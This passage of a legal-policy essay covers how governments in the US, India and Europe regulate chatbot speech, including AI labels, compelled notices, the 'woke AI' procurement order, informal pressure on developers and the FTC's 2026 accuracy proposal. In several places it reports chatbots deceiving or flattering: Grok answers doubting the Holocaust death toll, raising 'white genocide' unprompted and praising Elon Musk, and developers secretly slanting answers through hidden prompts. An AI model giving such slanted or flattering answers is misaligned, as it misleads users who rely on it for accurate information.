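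Both laws require labels based on whether AI made the content, regardless of whether it is true, so an accurate AI-generated video of how a vaccine works gets a label and a lie typed by hand does not. This means the labels don't address falsehoods, but it is also the main reason they are easier to defend. The developer knows whether its model made a picture, so no ministry has to decide what the picture should have shown. The label is also the same for content that flatters the government and content that attacks it.

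India's Supreme Court came close to drawing this distinction in *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999), when it upheld a rule that cinemas show short educational films. The court said that a duty to carry information does not violate free speech if it helps people make informed decisions, but may violate it if it makes someone spread propaganda or "a partisan or distorted point of view". An origin label fits the permitted kind well. If the government's fact check unit had been able to order labels, it would have had to prove that its verdict on criticism of the government was not partisan.

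European courts would ask whether the label was proportionate. It also matters who appears to be speaking. In 1997 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld compulsory warnings on cigarette packets. It found no interference with the manufacturers' freedom of opinion, because buyers could see that the warnings came from public authorities. The court indicated that requiring a company to present the state's view as its own would be different. A visible banner on a chatbot's answer, attributed to the state, therefore has a better chance of being upheld in Germany than an instruction hidden in the system prompt.

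Origin labels can still raise legal problems in the United States. *Zauderer* concerns what sellers say about their products, but the person who must carry the label is often an author, as Kohls was when California wanted labels on his parody. It may also become less clear whether AI wrote something. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the First Amendment* (2025) raises the concern that people and AI will come to write most things together, and its author had used a model to proofread that very column. If a spelling check is enough to trigger the label, the label will tell readers very little.

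### A vaccine notice in three wordings

Suppose a state requires chatbots to attach a notice to answers about childhood vaccines. The legislature is considering three texts:

1. "An AI model wrote this answer. No doctor has checked it."
2. "Large studies have found no link between childhood vaccines and autism."
3. "This answer spreads dangerous doubts about vaccines."

The notice that no doctor has reviewed the answer would probably survive a challenge in an American court. It describes the service, the developer can verify it, and it helps a parent decide how much to rely on the answer. The state should require it on all health answers, because requiring it only when the model criticised vaccines would discriminate by viewpoint. The state should also exempt services whose answers doctors do review, because the notice would be false there. The notice also fits India's informed-decision test,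 and European law already has a similar rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

The sentence about large studies is accurate. One Danish study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine followed more than 650,000 children and found no increased risk of autism. In the United States, however, accuracy alone would not make the requirement constitutional. Because the sentence is about vaccines rather than the chatbot, a court would probably refuse to apply *Zauderer*, as the Supreme Court did in *NIFLA*, and would ask why the state could not run its own advertisements. A judge who took "uncontroversial" to mean only "well established" might be more receptive, but would still have to explain why the notice counted as commercial speech.

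The legislature could try to fix this by attributing the claim to federal health officials. But in November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its page on vaccines and autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. If a law had required chatbots to repeat the agency's current position, their message would have reversed that day without any change in the research. Courts have reason to be wary of attribution because it makes a notice literally true whatever the officials say.

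Courts in India and Europe would be more likely to uphold a requirement to include the same sentence. Indian judges could treat it as information that helps parents decide, although a court that saw it as a restriction on speech would find no public health ground in Article 19(2). European law recognises protecting health as a legitimate aim for restricting speech, and a short, attributed notice supported by good evidence might well be proportionate.

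The notice about dangerous doubts would fail in the United States and probably in India and Europe too. It makes the developer denounce its own model's answer in the state's terms, and it takes one side of an argument about how people should discuss risk. The notice could also be false. Health authorities acknowledge that some COVID-19 vaccines have, in rare cases, caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. If a parent asked about that and the chatbot answered accurately, the state would still require the notice.

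## Contracts, investigations and informal pressure

A government that could not lawfully order a developer to make its chatbot condemn its own answers can still refuse to buy the chatbot. An official can also open an investigation, or mention a possible one in a letter to the developer. Informal pressure, called jawboning in the United States, is the use of official threats or inducements to change private speech without a binding order. It is harder to challenge than a statute because companies often give way quietly, which makes their decisions look voluntary.

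Officials may also complain about a chatbot's answers and spend public money on the tools they think work best. Courts have to distinguish these ordinary activities from threats.

### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", which sets two principles for the models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and bars its developer from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its output.

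The neutrality principle makes an exception for partisan or ideological judgements that the user asked for or can readily find out about. The White House therefore accepts disclosure, for instance of the system prompt, as compliance. A developer whose published rules tell its model to respect people's pronouns could argue that it has complied, because users can read the rules. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so a seller could not excuse a wrong answer about employment figures by publishing the instruction that caused it.

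The budget office's guidance of December 2025 repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to request four things from every seller: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it. They must also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the seller then pays to have the model removed.

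Merve Hickok, who heads an AI policy group, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) that the guidance is too weak because sellers evaluate their own models and agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her group and others had warned the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing answers that included doubts about the Holocaust death toll. In March 2026 the administration was still expanding its use of Grok. If agencies later punished a rival company for less serious errors in its model, the company could use that history as evidence that officials were enforcing the principles against views they disliked.

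### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, turned the principles into contract language. Its first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order. It again named diversity, equity and inclusion, and it omitted the exception for judgements that users had requested or could see. It also barred a system from refusing requests because of the seller's policies. The draft would have let the government test the system for "unsolicited ideological content" with benchmarks that it had no duty to disclose to the seller.

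GSA published a revised draft on June 17, 2026. It referred to ideological dogma in general and identified training data, fine-tuning and system prompts as ways for bias to enter a model (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Companies still objected. Many contractors resell or run models that other companies developed, and a trade coalition protested that these contractors could not "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

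The final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, is much milder. Its main duty is that contractors use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It drops the ban on partisan judgements, but the government can still test for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes output more biased or less truthful.

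Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles". But Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the testing language could be code for a decision that certain content is ideological "and therefore we won't work with you". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a seller, though with less room to do so than under the earlier drafts.

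The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, but not tools that a contractor uses only internally, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

### What a buyer may demand

A minister who hires a speechwriter can insist that the speeches reflect the minister's views. The government can argue that it has similar control over a chatbot that drafts letters for a federal agency.

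The government's best precedent is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Federal regulations barred family planning projects from using certain grants to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Supreme Court upheld the regulations 5–4. It reasoned that the government could fund one activity without funding another, and that a clinic's staff remained free to discuss abortion in a separate project with other money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court also let Congress tell a grant-making agency to consider "general standards of decency". It accepted wording that would be too vague in a criminal law because the government was acting as a patron.

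In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged the executive order "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly worded. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order "patently unconstitutional" on the day Trump signed it. In letters to the heads of Google's parent company, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, Markey (2025) argued that the government was using its contracts to pressure companies to adopt political viewpoints. He predicted that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would avoid output that might upset the administration.

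Markey's objection falls under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from using a benefit to control speech that it could not regulate directly. The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that doing so would alienate governments and the sex workers they were trying to help. The Supreme Court ruled for them, six to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. The requirement was of the second kind, because a group that has adopted an official belief to get a grant can't credibly drop it when spending its own money.

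Under the two cases, the rule is fairly clear when the government's product is separate from the public's. An agency may require a chatbot for its own staff to give official casualty figures, just as it may require its press officers to give them, but it may not make the purchase conditional on the company's public version giving the same figures.

However, both products usually run on the same model. A company can cheaply give federal users a different system prompt or output filter, but separate post-training costs much more. The order concerns how developers make their models, and the final clause mentions training as well as configuration. A company might therefore change the model for all users to satisfy the government. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) raised the same possibility, citing the size of the government's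 purchases. Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) went further and predicted censorship and worse access to information online. From the free-market side, R Street's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* warned of government overreach.

These predictions are plausible, but an economic incentive is not enough to bring a contract within *Alliance for Open Society*. The condition in that case applied to everything the groups said. The order applies to the model an agency buys, and the company can still sell a different one to everyone else, even if it would rather not pay for two. A court would therefore probably uphold the order as written. A developer would have a much better case if an agency rejected its model because of its public chatbot's answers.

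The order is also vulnerable to a claim of viewpoint discrimination. *Finley* left room for a challenge if the government used its money to penalise disfavoured views. David Sacks, who helped design the order as the White House's AI adviser, told reporters that among the ideological biases it addressed, "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A rejected seller would cite that remark as evidence of viewpoint discrimination. The final clause's neutral wording helps the government, but it would not protect an official who failed a model for discussing systemic racism and passed one that discussed critics of that idea.

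### When a buyer punishes a critic

A government may end a contract because the product is poor, but not to punish the seller's opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler in Kansas lost his county contract after criticising the county board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors against this kind of retaliation. The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a bidder with no existing contract, so protection is less certain for a developer that has never sold to the government.

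A dispute over military use of Anthropic's model Claude tested these constitutional limits in 2026. Anthropic wanted safeguards against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened to end the contract, label the company a "supply-chain risk" and possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. It set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27, according to a statement from Senator Markey's office (2026).

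Anthropic then sued over three measures: a presidential instruction to all agencies to stop using its technology, a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cutting the company off from military-related business, and the supply-chain label (internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*). In March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. The department had justified the label in its own records by citing the company's "hostile manner through the press" (extracts in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). Lin called this classic illegal retaliation. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

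The ruling was preliminary, and it concerned what the company told journalists, not what its model told users. Still, its reasoning would help a developer that publicly refused a truth mandate. Under that reasoning, the government could buy a different model but could not try to ruin the developer by warning away its other customers. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, the administration also threatened the federal funding of states whose AI laws it considers too burdensome.

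### Threats passed through someone else

Rhode Island's legislature created a commission "to encourage morality in youth" in 1956. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would later visit to ask what they had done in response. One distributor, Max Silverstein, stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned his unsold copies.

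In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), four publishers challenged a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered objectionable for minors. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, but the Supreme Court held that the notices worked as orders, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from public officers. The ruling lets a speaker sue even when officials pressured someone else, which matters whenever a government approaches a developer about what users may read.

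*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to a financial regulator. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, urged them to reconsider their ties with gun groups. According to the NRA's complaint, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of their legal violations if they stopped insuring such groups. The case had not reached trial, so the Court assumed the complaint was true. It held unanimously that the NRA had a claim, even though some of the insurance policies were illegal. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and to enforce insurance law, but not to use that law to punish the NRA's advocacy.

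In 2025, however, the appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages when earlier cases had not made their conduct clearly unlawful. An AI developer that wants protection should therefore seek an injunction while the pressure continues.

### Proving that the pressure changed anything

The NRA could show the pressure's effect because insurers cut ties with the group. Social media users had much more difficulty showing this in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. Officials had sent many messages, some angry, and a White House spokeswoman had mentioned legal reform. An appeals court found that some officials had probably coerced the platforms.

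The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, without deciding whether the messages were coercive. Justice Barrett explained that the platforms had begun restricting such posts before most of the messages, and had their own reasons to do so. Each plaintiff therefore had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic, and that the platform then restricted that plaintiff's posts on it. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that this was likely to happen again, and by then the officials' campaign had largely ended.

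Chatbot users would find this even harder. Platforms often tell users when they remove a post, but developers don't announce when a model's answer to a question changes. Models also change with every version, for many reasons. To make a good case, a user would need to have asked the model the same questions many times before and after the official's message, and would need internal documents that explained the change. A new line in a system prompt the day after a minister's phone call would be much better evidence than a gradual shift between two versions.

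When an official publicly takes credit for a company's removal of content, it becomes difficult to argue later that the company acted on its own. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook, after contact from the Justice Department, had removed a group used to track immigration agents in Chicago. The group's organiser sued, along with the maker of an app that Apple had removed. In *Rosado v. Bondi* (2026), a federal judge in Chicago granted a preliminary injunction.

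### Missouri's letters about presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after three of six chatbots asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism put Trump last. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to rank anyone. Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies designed their chatbots' answers. He suggested that the rankings might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law and questioned whether the companies deserved their federal protection from liability. A year earlier, his office had argued in the Supreme Court, in *Murthy*, that federal officials must not pressure technology companies about speech.

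The best defence of the letters is that a consumer protection office may investigate false advertising. If a company promises that its chatbot is free of political bias, the office can ask what testing supports the promise. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and no record could prove a different order correct. Bailey also began with answers he disliked about one politician, not with a customer who had relied on an advertisement. He had legal power over the companies, named a law they might have broken and demanded documents. These facts bring the letters close to *Bantam Books*, even if he never intended to sue.

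Courts have treated an investigation itself as an injury. Bailey had earlier demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. A federal judge in Washington blocked the demand in August 2024 as probable retaliation. A year later another judge there blocked a similar demand by the Federal Trade Commission. Media Matters cited reporting it had dropped because of the investigations.

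A company may be unable to sue over government pressure that hasn't changed its behaviour. After Twitter banned Trump, Texas's attorney general demanded the company's moderation records. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Twitter's suit in *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022) because Twitter could ignore the demand until a state court enforced it and had not shown that the demand chilled its speech. The Supreme Court has since made such suits somewhat easier. In *First Choice* (2026), it let a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres sue in federal court over New Jersey's demand for donors' names.

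The four companies could have used these cases against Missouri, but they had commercial reasons to answer politely. A user who sued to restore the old rankings would have to prove that a company changed its model because of the letter. Without internal company documents, the suit would probably fail under *Murthy*.

### Europe's risk duties

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts pressure on platforms through binding duties that do not specify the outcome. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" every year and then reduce them. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover if their measures are not reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Act's preamble mentions disinformation as a source of risk, so a company that ignores lawful falsehoods may violate its duty even though the Act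 does not ban them.

Companies first signed the EU's disinformation code in 2018, and since July 2025 a stronger version has served as a benchmark under the Act. Signatories promise, for example, to cut advertising income for disinformation and to work with fact-checkers. Signing is voluntary, and Twitter, now X, left in 2023. However, the Act's preamble states that the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to take part in such a code when it decides whether a company has broken the law, so a company that faces a possible fine may not feel free to refuse.

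In a 2025 report, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee called the Act a foreign censorship threat. It argued that European regulators push platforms to change their worldwide rules, which restricts what Americans can say. The Commission replies that nothing in the Act requires a platform to remove lawful content, that companies can reduce risks in other ways, and that users can contest removals. It adds that platforms make more than 99 percent of their moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms of service.

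The reply is right about the text, and the Act's safeguards for users are stronger than any the Bombay judges found in India's fact check rule. The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence, because a platform worried about a fine would write stricter terms of service, and every removal under them would then count as the platform's own decision. The figure doesn't show whether platforms would have removed the posts anyway. The users in *Murthy* lost because of the same problem of causation.

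The Commission's enforcement record gives some support to each side. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading account badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. None of those findings required anyone to decide whether a post was true. But the case, which opened in 2023, also covered X's measures against "information manipulation", and the Commission left that part undecided when it imposed the fine.

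The clearest example of a threat is a letter that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, sent to Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Breton warned about the spread of harmful content and referred to the open proceedings against X. The Commission said afterwards that he had not agreed the timing or wording with its president. An American court would find the letter hard to distinguish from the conduct alleged in *Vullo*, because a regulator with a pending case was writing about a political conversation that had not yet taken place.

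Chatbots come under these duties when they form part of a large service. In 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about Bing's generative AI features, including the risk that false answers would mislead voters. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok's use on X, mainly over sexual deepfakes. When a regulator asks a company to reduce false answers about voting dates, the facts are easy to check. The same duty would be far more troubling if officials used it to question a model's account of immigration or the war in Ukraine.

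European law makes pressure of this kind difficult to challenge early. A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a fine, but generally not a letter or recommendation, because the courts can annul only measures with binding legal effects. In 2018 the Court of Justice rejected Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling for that reason. The European Court of Human Rights is more flexible. In *Wille v. Liechtenstein* (1999), the country's prince had told a senior judge by letter that he would not appoint him to public office again, because of an opinion the judge had expressed in a lecture. The Court found that the letter alone violated the judge's freedom of expression. Its reasoning could help a developer that received an explicit threat from a national government, but not one that was worried without having been threatened.

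### How to recognise coercion

American courts often use four factors that the Supreme Court discussed in *Vullo* to decide whether an official's message is coercive: its tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood it as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, but power matters a great deal because the same words are less threatening from an official who can do nothing to the company.

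Suppose a health official writes to a developer that its chatbot is wrong about a vaccine, encloses three studies and asks for a correction. That is persuasion, even if the letter is rude. If the official adds that the department will soon decide whether to renew the company's hospital contract, the developer has reason to read the letter as a threat. The contract has nothing to do with the studies, and an official relying on the evidence would not need to mention it. In India, reminding a platform about its safe harbour might have the same effect.

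The request itself can also help show whether an official is coercing a company. Asking how the company tests medical answers leaves the conclusion to the company, unlike supplying the sentence its model should use. Repeated contact after a refusal and deadlines with no legal basis are signs of coercion. Secrecy is another, since publishing a complaint lets other people judge whether it is fair. Public criticism can still be coercive, as Bondi's announcement about Facebook showed.

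The best evidence of coercion is usually what happens after a company refuses an official's request to change a model's answer. If the company keeps the answer and the official publishes a rebuttal, the company had a real choice. If an investigation, a cancelled contract or a warning to other customers follows within days, a court will want to know why. Many companies never refuse, so an observer may have to rely on the official's messages, the dates of changes to the system prompt, and the model's answers to the same question before and after those changes.

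## A worked case: the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy and Colorado's AI law

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, proposed to treat some hidden slants in AI models as deceiving their users. It named Colorado's AI law as one reason a company might introduce such a slant. Colorado regulates AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and the Trump administration argues that the state's rules against discrimination lead models to give false answers.

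### What the FTC proposed

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't normally have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the agency applies this test to AI. The FTC claims that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask and would expect, as well as technology and resources allow. Reasonable users therefore expect a system to aim for accurate answers, and a company that secretly steers its model towards a different goal may deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers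 to factual questions in order to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

A wrong answer that results from the limits of the technology is not a violation, though a company could still deceive users by understating how often its model is wrong. The FTC also doesn't object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026).

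A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to prioritise, but the FTC requires the notice to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect from the company's marketing and from AI in general. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

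The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company might steer its model to comply with a state law such as Colorado's, but maintains that this may still deceive consumers. It adds that Section 5 would preempt, or override, a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers, because the two would conflict.

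### An executive order's "truthful outputs"

The idea came from Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, in which the White House gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (Jung 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*). The White House also objected in the order that Colorado's law might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently.

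The phrase "truthful outputs" makes sense only if a model's answers are true until somebody alters them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups that filed a joint comment, object that no unaltered model exists, because a developer has to make choices in post-training before a model is useful. They are right that an adjustment can make an answer more accurate as well as less. But they go too far in calling accuracy incoherent for language models, since a developer that trained its model to give the wrong date for an election would make it less accurate.

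The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on July 1 after a 2–0 vote, almost four months past the president's deadline. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on July 7, and the public had until July 31 to comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since.

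A company that dislikes the proposal can do little in court for now, because federal courts generally review only final agency actions. Even a final version would not be legally binding. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. A court would probably not consider the FTC's theory until the agency used it against a particular company.

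### The case for the FTC

On a narrow reading, the proposal doesn't dictate what any model must treat as true. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the legal analysis concerns statements about AI models, not statements by them. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as free of political slant, but a hidden system prompt instructs the model to favour one party's tax plan. The FTC could prove its case by comparing the advertisement with the prompt, without knowing which tax plan is better. On this reading, the company could still sell a partisan chatbot if it were open about the slant.

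The First Amendment would do little to protect that company. False advertising has no protection under *Central Hudson*, and *Alvarez* left laws against fraud in place. Sayyed (2026) accepts the FTC's authority over such claims and lists recent FTC cases against AI companies. Two of these involved claims that buyers could test, DoNotPay's that its chatbot could replace a lawyer and Workado's about the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text.

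The proposal also excludes the mistakes that would make a strict accuracy rule impossible to obey. It concerns the company's honesty about its product's aims more than the accuracy of each answer. This addresses much of the objection that officials would be deciding what is true.

However, the narrow reading applies only if a company has made a promise. The FTC's evidence includes OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, contrasts these with the FTC's usual cases, in which companies charged hidden fees or claimed without evidence that a product prevented disease. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally favours lighter regulation, compares Grok's slogan to puffery, the vague boasting that advertising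 law allows.

So the FTC also relies on an implied promise. It argues that users' expectations come partly from "the inherent value proposition of AI systems as tools to solve human problems" (quoted in the ACLU's 2026 comment). If merely selling a chatbot creates the promise, every developer has made it. The proposal would then work as an accuracy standard for the whole market, which a developer could avoid only by publishing a notice that satisfied the FTC.

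There is little evidence about what users expect. Public Knowledge and the other two groups note that the FTC cites no survey, consumer study or complaint data. ICLE collects warnings from six companies, such as OpenAI's statement that "accuracy will never reach 100%". But users who are warned that a model makes mistakes haven't been told that its developer deliberately slanted it, so these disclaimers answer only part of the FTC's case. The privacy group EPIC contends in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that people expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. It cites a poll in which 75 percent wanted companies that use AI for decisions on jobs, loans and housing to prove that it doesn't discriminate. But what people want the law to require is not quite the same as what they think a product does.

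### Whose speech the FTC would reach

Most of the people who commented on free speech argued that the FTC would in practice regulate the model, though the FTC would say that it regulates advertising. The ACLU compares a developer's rules for its model to the content rules of the platforms in *Moody*. OpenAI's published rules, for instance, bar ChatGPT from producing gore and require it to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. The ACLU argues that *Moody* forbids using deception law to even out the ideological balance of such choices. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group that had asked for the public consultation, complains that the draft never explains how the First Amendment could permit it.

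Public Knowledge and its partners explain how a rule about advertising becomes a rule about the model itself. A company that makes a false claim can normally comply by dropping the claim. Under the proposal, a company that has called its model accurate would have to build the model to the FTC's idea of accuracy or attach a disclaimer. They ask readers to imagine the same demand made of a newspaper that promises to report the truth. Cato makes the comparison with real slogans, pointing out that many readers doubt that the *New York Times* prints "all the news that's fit to print", and many viewers doubted that Fox News was "fair and balanced", but hardly anyone thinks the FTC should decide whether those slogans are true.

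The comparison is good where the FTC relies on general praise for a product, but weaker where a company has made a specific promise about its own conduct. If a newspaper promised readers that advertisers never saw its reviews before publication, but sent them to advertisers for approval, a deception case would not require anyone to judge the reviews.

The FTC's position on whether model output is protected speech is unclear. In a footnote that ICLE quotes, the agency asserts that a state could not constitutionally restrict "truthful speech because it might lead another person" to discriminate. That argument treats a model's answers as protected speech when Colorado regulates them. The FTC calls the issue "orthogonal" to its proposal, but a developer accused of deceptive steering would cite the footnote in its defense.

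### Viewpoint and vagueness

Both of the FTC's main examples involve ideas from the same side of politics. One is the developer correcting "historical injustices", and the other is a company sacrificing accuracy to "so-called 'equity'". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF read this as proof that the agency has marked one side of a political debate as disfavoured. Cato, which is unsympathetic to those ideas, reaches the same conclusion.

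An example in a guidance document is not an enforcement action, and the FTC could still answer the charge by bringing its first case against a model with a hidden slant to the right. If it brought cases only against companies whose models slanted left, *R.A.V.* would give those companies a strong defence, even for advertising the state may otherwise punish. The three groups already see unequal treatment, because the FTC took no action against xAI after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and, after another update, lavishly praised Elon Musk. Agencies have many possible cases to choose from, so inaction proves little by itself, but a later defendant would certainly raise it.

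They also warn that another administration could use the same theory to declare that a model's account of climate science or vaccines suppressed accuracy. The CDC's reversal on vaccines and autism shows how quickly an official position can change.

The proposal is vague where developers most need guidance. Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "best output". The agency concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Cato asks how the FTC would tell a deliberate slant from an ordinary mistake, given that only the slant is unlawful. A hidden instruction would show that the slant was deliberate, but if the FTC had only the model's answers, it would have to decide what a neutral model would have written.

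A court might be less troubled by this vagueness than by vagueness in a criminal law. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually seeks an order against the practice, and large penalties follow only if the company breaks the order. Still, an investigation can be expensive, and *FCC v. Fox* would protect a company that had no fair warning.

One of Cato's examples is less convincing. After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, the company re-released it with stronger safety filters that send some questions to a less capable model. Cato thinks this rerouting would look deceptive under the proposal. But the FTC has said preventing cyberattacks is not a problem, and a company can easily tell users when it has switched models.

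### Restraint, pressure and confession

Public Knowledge and its partners call the proposal a prior restraint, relying on *Bantam Books*, the case about Rhode Island's lists of unsuitable books. The comparison is only partly persuasive. Rhode Island's lists named particular titles, and a police officer followed up on them. The FTC has published a theory addressed to a whole industry. It does not forbid any particular answer, and a developer can release its model and contest any case later. Under *Alexander*, the term "prior restraint" would fit much better if the FTC obtained an order telling one company how its model must answer.

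Informal pressure is the more realistic worry, because a company may change its model to avoid attracting attention. Cato recalls that the FTC made a very similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple that the selection of stories in Apple News might deceive users. The joint comment offers another example that doesn't hold up. It suggests that an FTC inquiry into "censorship" by social media companies led Meta to loosen its rules on hateful language, but Meta announced that change in January 2025 and the inquiry began in February. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because of the same difficulty with causation.

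The disclosure option may compel speech. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the notice would be a profession of belief, because the company would have to announce that it had put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy. That objection is sound if the FTC requires companies to use its own description. A developer that trains its model to mention the history of redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, probably believes that this makes answers about housing more accurate. *Zauderer* requires a compelled notice to be "purely factual" and "uncontroversial", and a notice that made the developer say otherwise would be neither.

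The objection is much weaker if the FTC would accept factual disclosures. A company could publish its system prompt and the principles used in post-training, and let users draw their own conclusions. The three groups say that requiring companies to publish an existing system prompt may be constitutional, and cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some openness of this kind. The White House accepted the same solution for federal purchases in Executive Order 14319. The FTC has not said whether it would accept it.

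### Where the critics disagree

The proposal's critics come from different camps. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight allied organisations want the FTC to withdraw it, as do EPIC and the three digital rights groups. ICLE wants a substantial revision. It agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state rules can hurt innovation, and would let the agency pursue specific false claims in advertising. The free-market R Street Institute (2026) also filed a comment.

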